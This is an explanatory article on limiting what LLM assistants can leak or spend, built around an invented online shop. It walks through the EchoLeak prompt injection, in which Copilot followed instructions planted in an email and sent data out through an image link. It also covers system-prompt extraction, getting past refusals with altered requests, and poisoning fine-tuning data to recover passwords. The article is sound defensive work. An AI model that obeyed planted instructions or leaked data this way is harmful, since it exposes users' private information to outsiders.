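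The benchmark also casts some doubt on how strong the harmless-question attack is. Averaged over four stores without defences, the attack retrieved 24.5% of the possible maximum, while a rival that Wang and colleagues had found weaker retrieved 60.9%. This is partly because the rival works well only when the attacker has the same embedding model as the application, and an outsider often won't know which model that is. Attacks continue to improve, and *SNAPRAG* (2026), published in November, claims to extract more with fewer queries than earlier methods.

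Neither benchmark tested per-user permission checks. In both, anyone who can send a question can search the whole data store, so the defences have to rely on the question, the similarity score or the answer for signs that something is wrong. The shop has better information because it knows who has signed in.

### When an outsider plants the text

The dishonest customer can read stolen data on his own screen, but an outsider who plants text for the model to read needs a way to get the data out, because the answer goes to someone else. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack that did this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses how it worked. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it retrieved the email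 along with other material, followed the instructions and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Her software automatically loaded that address as if it were an image, which sent the details to the attacker. She did not have to click on anything, and at most she would have noticed a broken image.

Microsoft had three relevant defences, and each failed for a different reason:

- A classifier looked for instructions aimed at Copilot. It missed this email because the wording seemed to address the human recipient.
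- A filter removed outside links from answers. It recognised one way of writing a link but not another.
- A browser policy allowed pictures only from approved sites. One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that Copilot was a widely used commercial product, but the exploit is known only from a demonstration by researchers.

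EchoLeak also shows that exposure to the user is sometimes the wrong quantity to measure. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so if her permissions were correct, X(u) was empty. But the attacker was influencing the model too, and he could receive part of its output. If v is such an outsider, the exposure is

X(u, v) = R \ (E(u) ∩ E(v)),

or everything in R that the two of them are not both entitled to see. The attacker was entitled to none of the company's internal data, so all the internal data that Copilot could read for her was exposed to him.

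Unlike EchoLeak, the July 2026 campaign to extract encrypted reasoning from OpenAI's models was the work of real attackers.

| Case | Attacker | Data at risk | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised GPTs, 2024 | A user | Files uploaded by the GPTs' makers | Researchers extracted text from all 25 they tried |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider who sends an email | Whatever Copilot could read for the employee | Researchers built a working attack; no known victims |
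| Encrypted reasoning, July 2026 | Users of OpenAI's models | The models' hidden reasoning | Real attempts; success rate undisclosed |

None of these is a proven case of a criminal fooling a model into handing over customers' records. The intruder described earlier, who searched a victim's data warehouse, used stolen access and had no need to fool a model. Such thefts could have happened without anyone knowing, since an attack like EchoLeak leaves the victim little to notice. The three cases still show that the weakness exists in commercial products, and the shop would be unwise to wait for a proven theft before checking who is asking.

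### Checking permission before the model reads

Permission-aware retrieval attaches to each document a record of who may read it, and removes everything else from the search before the model receives any text. Let P(u) be the data that these records allow user u to read. The model's reach while answering u shrinks from R to R ∩ P(u), and the exposure becomes

X(u) = (R ∩ P(u)) \ E(u).

If the records are correct, P(u) contains nothing outside E(u), and X(u) is empty. At the shop, the exposure would fall from 199,999 customers' orders to none. A customer might still trick the model into searching for a neighbour's order, but the search would return nothing. In the *LeakDojo* formula, filters and better training reduce compliance. A permission check makes coverage of other people's records zero, so the product is zero even if the model complies every time.

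The application has to take the user's identity from the sign-in, because a customer could tell the model that he is someone else. It should also remove forbidden documents before it ranks the rest. If it picked the four best matches first and then discarded three that the user may not see, she would get only one document, even though there might be three more she could read. Many search systems keep their own copy of the permission records. If an employee leaves the finance team at noon and the copy updates at midnight, the assistant can show her finance documents for another 12 hours.

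The application can use the user's credentials instead of its own when it calls databases and other tools. The shop's lookup would then include proof that a particular customer had signed in, and the database itself would refuse to return anyone else's orders. This is safer than having the lookup function add the customer's identity to each query, because a programmer who forgets to add it in one new function exposes the whole table again. It is also more work, because the database needs rules for individual customers, and jobs that run overnight, when nobody is signed in, need their own restricted credentials.

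A company can also keep a separate store for each customer, so that a search in one cannot return a document from another. This suits a firm that serves 50 business clients, though the firm could still send a question to the wrong store. The shop would need 200,000 stores. Separate stores also don't control who can see what within a client, so an assistant that searches only one company's files can still show the chief executive's contract to a trainee.

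An output filter acts after the model has read the data, so it has to recognise a leak in whatever form the model writes it. A filter that blocks postcodes may miss one spelled out in words. nccdavid notes that an attacker can get past a filter that looks for the secret itself by having the model give it one letter at a time or in a standard encoding. Summaries are just as hard to filter, because a sentence can reveal a patient's illness without repeating any phrase from her file. Filters still help against accidents, such as an assistant including a stranger's full address in an otherwise appropriate answer.

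Limits on outgoing links act last, when the user's software displays the answer. They can be very effective against planted text, provided they have no exceptions like the ones EchoLeak exploited, but they do nothing against the dishonest customer, who can already read the answer. The simplest rule is never to load pictures from addresses the model has written, and to show its links as plain text. Users lose some convenience, and one might still copy a malicious address into a browser.

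| Defence | A user seeks someone else's data | An outsider plants text | Permission records are too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | Stops it | Limits the loss to what the victim may read | Fails |
| User's own credentials passed to tools | Stops it | Limits the loss to what the victim may read | Fails |
| Separate store per customer | Stops it between stores | Limits the loss to one store | Fails within a store |
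| Output filter | Catches some leaks | Catches some leaks | Catches some leaks |
| Limits on outgoing links | No effect | Closes the routes they cover | No effect |

The first two rows show why Copilot needed further protection. Checking the employee's permissions could not protect her from an email that exploited those permissions. Reddy and Gujral propose separating text from outside the organisation from internal documents and telling the model never to follow instructions in the outside text. That would help, but it again depends on the model treating labelled text as it was told to. Keeping outside emails away from the model whenever it handles confidential files would be a stronger protection, and Microsoft reportedly introduced options of this kind. The drawback is that Copilot may ignore an email the employee wanted it to use.

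The shop faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a delivery note, and the assistant reads the note while answering the customer waiting for the parcel. The instructions could make the assistant look up anyone's order, unless a permission check limits it to that customer's own orders. If the chat window also does not load web addresses from the model's answers, the attacker has no automatic way to receive even those orders.

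### When the permissions are already wrong

A permission check enforces the permission records, including any mistakes in them. Suppose a company has 50,000 internal documents and its records let all staff open 10,000 of them, including 200 that someone shared by mistake. For an ordinary employee who is entitled to the other 9,800, (R ∩ P(u)) \ E(u) contains those 200 documents. The check will allow access to all 200. Passing on the employee's own credentials would give the same result, because those credentials open the same files.

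The sharing mistakes predate the assistant, but it makes them easier to run into. An employee used to see a payroll file shared by mistake only if she knew it existed or came across it in a folder, but now a search by meaning will find it.

Correcting the records is slow when there are 50,000 documents and nobody remembers why many of them are shared. The company can reduce the exposure sooner by narrowing R. If it connects the assistant to only 2,000 reviewed documents, the assistant cannot show an employee any other document that was shared by mistake, and the company can add more folders as it checks them. The company could also rewrite the stored documents to remove private details, but this is expensive. Qi, Sahu and colleagues estimated that one such method would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days for a store of 517,000 emails.

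## System prompts and training data

A permission check can keep a stored document out of the model's input, but it cannot keep out the system prompt, which the model needs in every conversation. It also cannot protect text the model learned in training, because the weights hold that text and the same weights are used for every user. Both are therefore within the model's reach for every user. If exposure is reach minus entitlement, they are exposed to any user who is not entitled to them.

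The shop could vary its system prompt, for example by leaving trade discounts out of the version for ordinary customers. That protects the omitted information, but the rest of the prompt remains in the model's context during each conversation. Varying the weights would mean training a separate model for each of 200,000 customers.

### Recovering a system prompt

Many developers want to keep their prompts private. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, call prompts developers' core assets because anyone who obtains one can build an equivalent service. They collected 961 prompts, including 233 that had already leaked from customised GPTs, and tried to extract them from several models. Within one family of models, the larger ones leaked more. Long prompts were harder to recover whole, but fragments were easy to extract. When prompts averaged 663 tokens, Llama 2 models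 with seven billion parameters almost always revealed at least 12 consecutive tokens. The models were more likely to reveal long tool descriptions word for word than ordinary instructions of similar length. An attacker could therefore probably learn the name and arguments of the shop's order lookup tool.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated the work with a coding agent. The agent had 28 conversational techniques, half of them single messages and half spread over several turns. It chose the technique with the highest value of

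r + √2 × √(ln N / n),

where r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The first term favours techniques that have worked, and the second favours those the agent has hardly tried. The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

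For most of these models, the researchers did not have the true system prompt, so they measured agreement between answers. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, both across repeated attempts with one technique and across different techniques. An average of at least 0.7 counted as success. All 41 models met this threshold, 33 of them after a single direct request.

That 100% success rate is weaker than it sounds, because a model that gives the same vague description of itself every time will pass a test of agreement. By the researchers' grading, 68% of the recovered prompts contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, 29% contained specific rules, and only Grok's (2%) reproduced actual wording. Eleven models also named the wrong company as their developer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on other companies' models, which suggests that some answers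 came from training rather than a system prompt.

The cases with a known prompt are better evidence. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the agent's version scored 0.89 for similarity to it. Claude Code disclosed its 6,973-token instructions when the researchers asked for them. The text they recovered from one of its helper agents scored 0.94 for similarity to text that someone else had taken from the software package.

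The researchers also tested prompts they had written on four leading models of the time, with three levels of protection. Average similarity was 0.72 with no protection, 0.68 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.59 when the prompt also described the attack techniques and how to respond to them. The instruction alone did not help with Claude Opus 4.5. These scores measure closeness in meaning, not the share of the text recovered, so the prompts of two similar assistants might score fairly high without any leak. Newer models may also resist better. Even so, a developer should assume that a determined user can learn the substance of a system prompt.

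### Whether a prompt is a secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. A prompt that took months to refine may still be worth a great deal to a competitor, but its value does not make it easier to hide.

Hiding the system prompt could still have some security benefit. Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as reconnaissance, since an attacker who knows the exceptions to a rule can design a request that fits one of them. OWASP argues that an attacker can work out most of the rules anyway by using the application and watching its answers, and that the real fault is putting something in the prompt that belongs elsewhere. OWASP's view seems right for security. A developer might add an instruction against disclosure to deter casual copying, but shouldn't rely on it to protect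 anything important.

Keys and passwords should never be in a prompt. Suppose the shop's assistant checks parcels with a courier, and the prompt includes the courier's access key so that the model can put it in each request. A visitor who extracts the key can query the courier as the shop. The model doesn't need the key, because the shop's server can add it after the model proposes the request.

Rules can appear in the prompt if software outside the model also enforces them. OWASP's example is a bank whose chatbot prompt limits customers to $5,000 in transfers a day. A customer who discovers the limit gains nothing if the bank's payment system enforces it. If only the prompt imposes the limit, the bank is vulnerable even if the prompt never leaks.

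Published prices are harmless in a prompt, although they may go out of date. Putting a secret price there is risky. Suppose the shop lets its assistant haggle over returned goods and writes in the prompt that it will accept as little as $62 for a coat. A customer who extracts the prompt will offer $62. The shop could keep the minimum in its own code and pass the model only the decision to accept or reject each offer. But if the customer knows that the minimum is between $50 and $100, he can halve the range with each offer and find it to within a dollar in six tries. The shop therefore also has to limit the number of offers.

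### What a model memorises

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model outputs the text exactly or almost exactly. A model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, to claim extraction, because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

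A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so privacy research also considers how rare the text is. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines a string as k-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. A phone number that appears on only one webpage may be sensitive, unlike a software licence that appears on thousands.

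"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes a test of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had it generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, then searched for memorised text among those to which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. One method compared that probability with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the passage. Repetitive text is probable and easy to compress. Random digits are hard to compress, so a string of them with a high probability is likely to be memorised. The researchers checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked passages and found memorised text in 604. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private people.

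Chat models are harder to test than GPT-2, which continued whatever text it received, because their makers train them to converse. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues still got ChatGPT to emit training data by sending it simple, repetitive requests. They counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of likely training text, and the longest run was slightly over 4,000 characters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this account and then describes attempts to extract whole books.

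Ahmed and colleagues gave each of four models the opening words of a book and asked for the exact text that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then repeatedly asked each model to continue. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The share recovered includes only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order, and the cost includes only the requests to continue.

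| Model | Altered requests before success | Requests to continue | Share of the book recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank their safety. The book is also an extreme case, because most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised. Even 4% of this novel, though, is about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers also tested a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and none of these models is current.

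### A dispute over fine-tuned models

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) claim that fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text that it normally withholds. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

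Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the headline percentage, which counts any match of five or more words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. A capable model might produce many such matches by chance or by rearranging words from the summary. An attacker would also need the book itself to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the experiments cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

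A version of the paper that breaks the matches down by length largely supports him. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Some books still pass the stricter standard. With GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of *Coraline*. The headline figure is a poor measure of memorisation in general, but the central claim holds for at least some books. A developer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose, such as a writing assistant, may weaken the safeguards that kept it from reproducing memorised books.

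### Fine-tuning on customers' messages

Published novels are mainly a problem for the model provider and the novelists. The shop's customers are at risk if it fine-tunes a model on their messages. In *Combing for Credentials* (2022), Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues studied this risk in Smart Reply, a feature that suggests three short answers to an email or chat message. They fine-tuned two small models, one of them a version of GPT-2, on 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit. They inserted 100 invented secrets of each kind into this data, repeating each secret ten times.

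The attacker in this study could only send messages, read the suggested replies and plant text in the training data. Planting text is realistic for a service that learns from its users' messages, since an attacker can open two accounts and write to himself. He planted five exchanges in which a request for passwords received a list of made-up ones. After training, the model answered the same request with other people's passwords. One query recovered about 10 of the 100 passwords, and 20 slightly different queries recovered 37.

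The table shows how many of the 100 secrets of each kind the attacker recovered from the GPT-2 model with 20 queries. Differential privacy, in the last column, is a training method that limits the influence of any one record.

| Secret | Ordinary training | Training stopped early | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email name | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Password | 37 | 22 | 0 |
| Email name and password together | 17 | 1 | 0 |

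An attacker who could send input directly to the model, without the application's processing, recovered 31 complete logins instead of 17. When each secret appeared only once in the training data, 20 queries through the application recovered none. The models were tiny by current standards and the passwords were common, so the rates may not apply to a modern assistant. But similar conditions could arise at the shop, where a customer with a missing parcel might give her phone number in ten messages and anyone can write to customer service.

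### How many queries an attacker needs

An untargeted search for memorised text takes many samples. At the shop's cap of 30 messages an hour, one account would need more than two years to collect 600,000 passages. The output alone would cost the shop about $1,500, and the attacker would lack the probabilities that Carlini and colleagues used to sort their samples. A targeted search is much faster. The 480 requests that continued the Harry Potter novel would take 16 hours, and the 20 password queries would take less than an hour. The rate limit therefore hinders mainly attackers who have no specific text in mind.

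Repeated answers also help an attacker tell memorised text from invented text. In one set of 200,000 GPT-2 passages, several hundred were copies of the same website's user guidelines. A model is unlikely to invent the same long text hundreds of times. An attacker who wants a phone number can also ask for it repeatedly and check whether the digits match. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can repeat a mistake, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests with known system prompts, agreement correlated closely with accuracy (0.94).

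### Defences and what they cost

Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely. The Smart Reply results suggest that this can help a great deal, but it does not always prevent memorisation. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, yet Carlini and colleagues still extracted strings that appeared in only one document, sometimes many times within it. Deleting duplicate messages would not protect the customer who gave her phone number in ten different messages. The shop would also have to remove repeated phrases, which could delete standard wording that it wants the assistant to learn, such as its returns policy.

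Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, including its random steps, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In other words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. During training, developers usually provide this protection by limiting how far each record can move the weights and then adding random noise.

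Jayaraman and colleagues used an ε of 1 and a δ of 5 in a million. If a model that never saw a customer's message would print her phone number by chance with a probability of one in a million, training on that message could raise the probability to at most 7.7 in a million. But if the guarantee covers single messages and she gave the number in ten of them, the multiplier on the original probability grows from e^1, about 2.7, to e^10, about 22,000, and the guarantee gives little protection. The shop should therefore treat all of one customer's messages as a single record.

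Limiting what a model can learn from any one person makes training longer and usually makes the model less accurate. According to Carlini and colleagues, accuracy suffers because the model fails to learn rare cases. This is hard to avoid because the training procedure treats an unusual complaint from one customer much as it treats a secret.

Output matching compares each answer with known text and blocks copies. Google has such a filter, and Liu and colleagues received empty responses from Gemini for passages from several books, including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered the filter, but largely avoided it by changing their settings and rewording their requests. Matching works better for a fixed list of published works than for personal details. To block customers' phone numbers, the shop would need a list of them all, which it would also have to protect.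 The filter could also leak information, because a visitor could ask the assistant to repeat a number and learn from a blocked answer that it belonged to a customer.

The surest defence is to leave secrets out of the training data. An automatic scrubber can remove obvious ones, but the scrubbers in the Smart Reply study looked for patterns such as the @ sign, and the researchers chose secrets that would get past them. The shop could instead fine-tune on replies that its staff write to invented customers, though this takes staff time and the examples will miss some unusual situations that real customers get into. The model would still learn the shop's manner, and it could get real details through a lookup that checks who is asking. The shop can correct or delete a database record at any time, but to be sure of removing a phone number from a model's weights, it would have to retrain the model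 without that number.

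## Whether each dimension needs its own defence

Leaving customers' messages out of the training data protects their phone numbers, but it does not stop a visitor from having the shop's assistant write his essays. Most defences are narrow in this way, and the case for defending each dimension separately starts from that fact. It has four premises:

1. An attack can break one limit while obeying the other two.
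2. The harms fall on different people.
3. A control on one dimension does not bind the others.
4. Every control fails sometimes, and failures in two dimensions compound.

Therefore a developer needs a defence for each limit whose breach would matter.

The table of eight combinations established the first premise, and real cases support it. The man who got Python code from the Watsonville car dealership's chatbot didn't need to send thousands of messages or see anyone's records. But this premise shows only that the attacks are separate, and one strong defence might still stop them all.

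The second premise is that the losses fall on different parties. Off-purpose answers cost the shop money, a leaked order harms another customer, and copying the model harms its owner. A shop that ranked its defences by its own expected losses might put the permission check last, since a leak that nobody notices costs it nothing. Although the shop can choose to absorb its own losses, it cannot accept a leak on its customers' behalf. This still doesn't prove that the harms need separate controls, because one control can protect more than one party.

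### What each control leaves open

Most of the work falls to the third premise. The table sets five controls at the invented shop against four attacks.

| Control | Politely asking for a neighbour's order | Getting free coding help | Asking about one's own parcel 100,000 times | Using a stolen API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | No effect, since this is an order question | Stops most of it | No effect | No effect |
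| Permission check in the lookup | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cap of 30 messages an hour per account | No effect, since one question is enough | Allows 30 programs an hour per account | Spreads it over 139 days per account | No effect |
| Hard spending cap at the provider | No effect | Limits the bill | Limits the bill, then shuts off the assistant | Limits the bill, then shuts off the assistant |
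| Fixed answers | Sends the neighbour's details in a prewritten reply | Stops it | Lowers the cost of each question | No effect |

The controls have different gaps because they check different things. The topic filter checks the subject of a message, the permission check tests whether an order belongs to the customer, and the cap counts messages. A question about a neighbour's parcel is on topic and counts as one message, so only the permission check can catch it. The thief in the last column bypasses every control on the shop's server and is limited only by the provider's cap.

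Some controls affect more than one dimension. Fixed answers keep the assistant on topic and make it cheaper to run. OWASP recommends restricting the model's access to internal services and APIs as a defence against unbounded consumption, and the same restriction reduces data reach. A sign-in supplies the identity that both the message cap and the permission check need. The third premise is therefore true of the usual controls, but not of every possible one. A developer can limit all three dimensions without buying three products, but needs to check that each limit is enforced.

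### How two failures multiply

A permission check in ordinary code fails when a programmer leaves it out of a new function or when the software relies on an old approval. It then fails on every request of that kind, rather than at random, until somebody notices.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an invented case of this sort. An agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation grants it broad access at start-up instead of verifying each request. An attacker who takes over an outside scheduling component can then use the stored approvals to call sensitive account functions and, from there, reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

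When the check is missing, the size of the leak depends on several factors:

customers exposed = customers per answer × questions per hour per account × accounts × hours until someone stops it.

The total cannot exceed the shop's 200,000 customers. If the fault lets each answer list the orders of 50 customers, exposing everyone's orders takes 4,000 questions. The table shows how long that takes at 30 questions an hour, compared with one customer per answer.

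| Customers per answer | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 278 days | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.6 days | 8 minutes |

Longer answers speed up the leak 50 times and extra accounts 1,000 times, so together they speed it up 50,000 times. These figures assume that the attacker never sees the same customer twice, which is easy to arrange if order numbers run in sequence. If each answer brought up 50 customers at random, 4,000 questions would expose about 63% of all customers and 12,000 would expose about 95%. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker could ask those 12,000 questions in 24 minutes.

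Slowing the leak gives the shop time to react. If somebody notices it after a day, a single account will have collected 36,000 customers' orders, while 1,000 accounts will have collected every customer's orders within the first eight minutes. A working query limit can therefore leave most of the database unread when the shop finds out.

The shop also has to be able to see who is requesting what. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity. The shop's database has the same problem because its log shows only the shop's own login, whoever made the request. Passing the customer's identity to the database would protect the orders and show when one customer's session requested thousands of other people's orders. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack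 before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. A run of refused order lookups from one account would be such a sign.

Compounding can also make a minor breach serious. A 31st message is trivial by itself, but if the permission check is faulty, the same weak message cap can allow that fault to expose all customers instead of some.

### Permissions alone, or a spending cap alone

A developer could accept all four premises and still think that, with strict data permissions in place, the remaining problems are only nuisances. Writing someone an essay costs the shop a few cents, and the shop can cap its bill, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. David C offers a test that supports putting permissions first. He argues that when a model can call tools, prompt injection can do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.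 If the shop could safely give every customer direct access to its lookup function, tricking the model would not expose any more orders.

However, that test covers only what the tools can do, not the text the model writes or the tokens it uses. Even with perfect permissions, 1,000 accounts could run up $14,400 a day in programming requests, which would be a disaster for many small shops. The permission records can also be wrong, as they were for the misfiled payroll document. The objection is right about what to do first, and it becomes much stronger once the shop adds a hard spending cap, because the remaining problem is mostly off-purpose answers, which many shops could tolerate.

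Others might argue that the cap is enough for a small firm, because it has little to lose except money. This is a good argument for some applications, such as those for which Willison wants strict caps.

The argument is weak for the shop. Suppose each customer's order adds 100 tokens to an answer, so that an answer listing 50 customers uses 5,000 tokens and costs 5 cents. A cap of $100 a day would pay for 2,000 such answers, enough to expose 100,000 customers, and 1,000 accounts would reach the cap in four minutes. Looking up one neighbour's address would cost the shop 0.3 cents, well under the cap. A firm's size affects how much money it can afford to lose, but not its customers' interest in their privacy. A spending cap is enough only where the application cannot reach anything private and the developer can tolerate both an outage and whatever the model might write.

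### One monitor for all three

A developer might prefer to use a single monitor, a second model that reads every conversation to infer what the user is trying to do. In principle, it could detect a request for an essay, a script's repetitive questions and suspicious questions about strangers' orders. The monitor would be the only system to maintain, and it could catch attacks that nobody had listed in advance. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar approach, in which a second agent checks new tasks against policy before the first carries them out, but only as one layer among several.

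But a customer and a thief can ask about an order in the same words. The shop could tell the monitor who placed the order, but ordinary code could then compare the two identities without making a judgement that might be wrong. High cost can also arise without bad intent, from an agent stuck in a loop or an honest customer whose delivery note contains a planted puzzle. An attacker can also try to mislead the monitor, because it reads his words. The *LeakDojo* tests did this to an intent classifier by disguising requests.

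A shared monitor also makes the limits fail together. Suppose that an attack lasts an hour and that any control has a 1% chance of failing against it. If only the data control fails, one account at 30 questions an hour exposes 1,500 customers. If the query limit fails as well, the attacker can get all 200,000. With separate controls that fail independently, the average number exposed per attack is

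0.01 × 0.99 × 1,500 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 200,000 ≈ 35.

With one monitor enforcing both limits, it is

0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000.

The monitor does worse on average because one failure multiplies the other. If the losses added up instead, the arrangements would do equally badly. The figure of 35 is optimistic, since separate controls can share a fault. For example, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account might switch off both. Still, the comparison is a reason to keep the controls separate even if the monitor is as accurate as each of them.

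Official advice is also not to rely on one mechanism. ASD's ACSC calls for several overlapping layers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 Britain's NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. David C tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces the risk. A monitor is most useful where the other controls are weak, for example in detecting hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same question.

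### Free models and lost customers

Anyone can download a capable model and ask it about anything, so a topic limit on the shop's assistant keeps little knowledge from an attacker if a free model would give him the same answer. The shop still has other reasons to set a limit. It pays for every answer its assistant writes, whereas someone else has to supply the computing for a downloaded model. Demand for resold access persists despite free models. The shop's name also appears beside whatever its assistant writes, but not beside the output of a model on someone's own machine.

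The objection does succeed in one kind of case, where the assistant runs on an ordinary open model and the developer has capped the bill. Resellers then have little to gain from the assistant, so a topic limit mainly protects the developer's reputation. A developer who isn't worried about that could leave the limit out.

The last objection is that tight limits may drive away business worth more than the attacks would cost. For topic filters, the figures from the off-purpose tests largely support it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are off-topic and that each is a request for a program that costs the shop 2 cents. GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse would save the shop 96 cents and turn away nearly 60 customers, or about 1.6 cents saved per customer refused. The specialised classifier would save about 99 cents and turn away ten, or roughly 10 cents saved per customer refused. Some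 refused customers will reword the question and get their answer. But if a refusal costs the shop more than 10 cents on average, in lost sales or in staff time when the customer telephones instead, even the classifier loses money.

The calculation changes if off-topic answers could be dangerous or if a reseller has found the endpoint. It also doesn't apply to the other two limits. A permission check with correct records doesn't refuse anyone entitled to the data. A query cap can be loose and still work. At 60 messages an hour, one account exploiting the fault described above would need 2.8 days instead of 5.6, and hardly any honest customer would notice the cap.

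### An order of work for three deployments

These replies suggest that a developer should first guard against losses that nobody can undo and that fall on people who never agreed to them. Ordinary code should enforce the limits it can before any model judges a request. Controls that turn away honest users can wait until the developer has evidence of the problem those controls solve. The resulting order depends on the deployment.

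| Step | Public information bot | Support assistant with account data | Internal agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect it only to published material | Check the customer's identity on every lookup | Remove tools and permissions the task does not need |
| 2 | Set a hard spending cap, with an ordinary webpage as a fallback | Return one customer's data per answer and watch for refused lookups | Restrict what it can do while it reads outsiders' text |
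| 3 | Limit tokens per visitor and the length of answers | Set a token budget per account and a hard cap on the total | Require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo |
| 4 | Add a topic filter if resale or harmful answers become a problem | Add a topic filter after testing it on real messages | Limit the steps and tokens for each task, and be able to halt it at once |

A town library's assistant is an example of the first type. It answers questions about opening hours and borrowing rules from the library's own website. Everything it can read is already public, so no user can reach private data through it. The library's main risk is the bill. If 2,000 typical questions a day cost $6, a daily cap of $20 limits the worst day to $20, and visitors can still read the same information on the website once the assistant reaches the cap. Without a sign-in, visitors can easily evade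 a per-visitor limit, but limiting answers to 200 tokens makes the assistant nearly useless for writing computer programs. The spending-cap objection nearly succeeds here, but it would fail as soon as the library connected its loan records, so the library would need to add the identity check first.

The invented shop is of the second type. Its permission check comes first because one successful question can expose a customer's address. Limiting each answer to one customer's data comes next because it slows any leak through a faulty check by a factor of 50 and takes nothing away from customers asking about their own parcels. The same sign-in then supports the token budget. The shop would give the topic filter higher priority if it used a leading provider's model, because resellers and distillers would have more reason to look for its endpoint.

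When staff use an internal agent, off-purpose text may matter little to their employer, but an off-purpose action can be serious. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group allowed to delete logs. A topic filter might well pass the request as routine maintenance, but denying the agent permission to alter the logs would protect them however the insider worded the request.

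The agencies also give more ordinary examples of excess access, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. Correct staff permissions do not solve the problem of emails from outsiders, as EchoLeak showed. The second step therefore applies the rule David C endorses, that the agent loses access to privileged tools while it processes text from a stranger. For the third step, ASD's ACSC specifies that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an attacker who misled the agent about an action's effects could also persuade it that the action needed no approval.

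### How official guidance compares

The joint guidance emphasises permissions just as heavily. Its introduction tells organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It also addresses query volume, recommending rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows, and scope, advising developers to keep applications as small as possible. But it arranges its many recommendations by stage, from design to operation, and does not rank them. A shop with one programmer could not carry them all out and would have to choose. The guidance also treats heavy use mainly as a threat to a system's capacity, whereas a shop that pays by the token may go over budget long before anything slows down.

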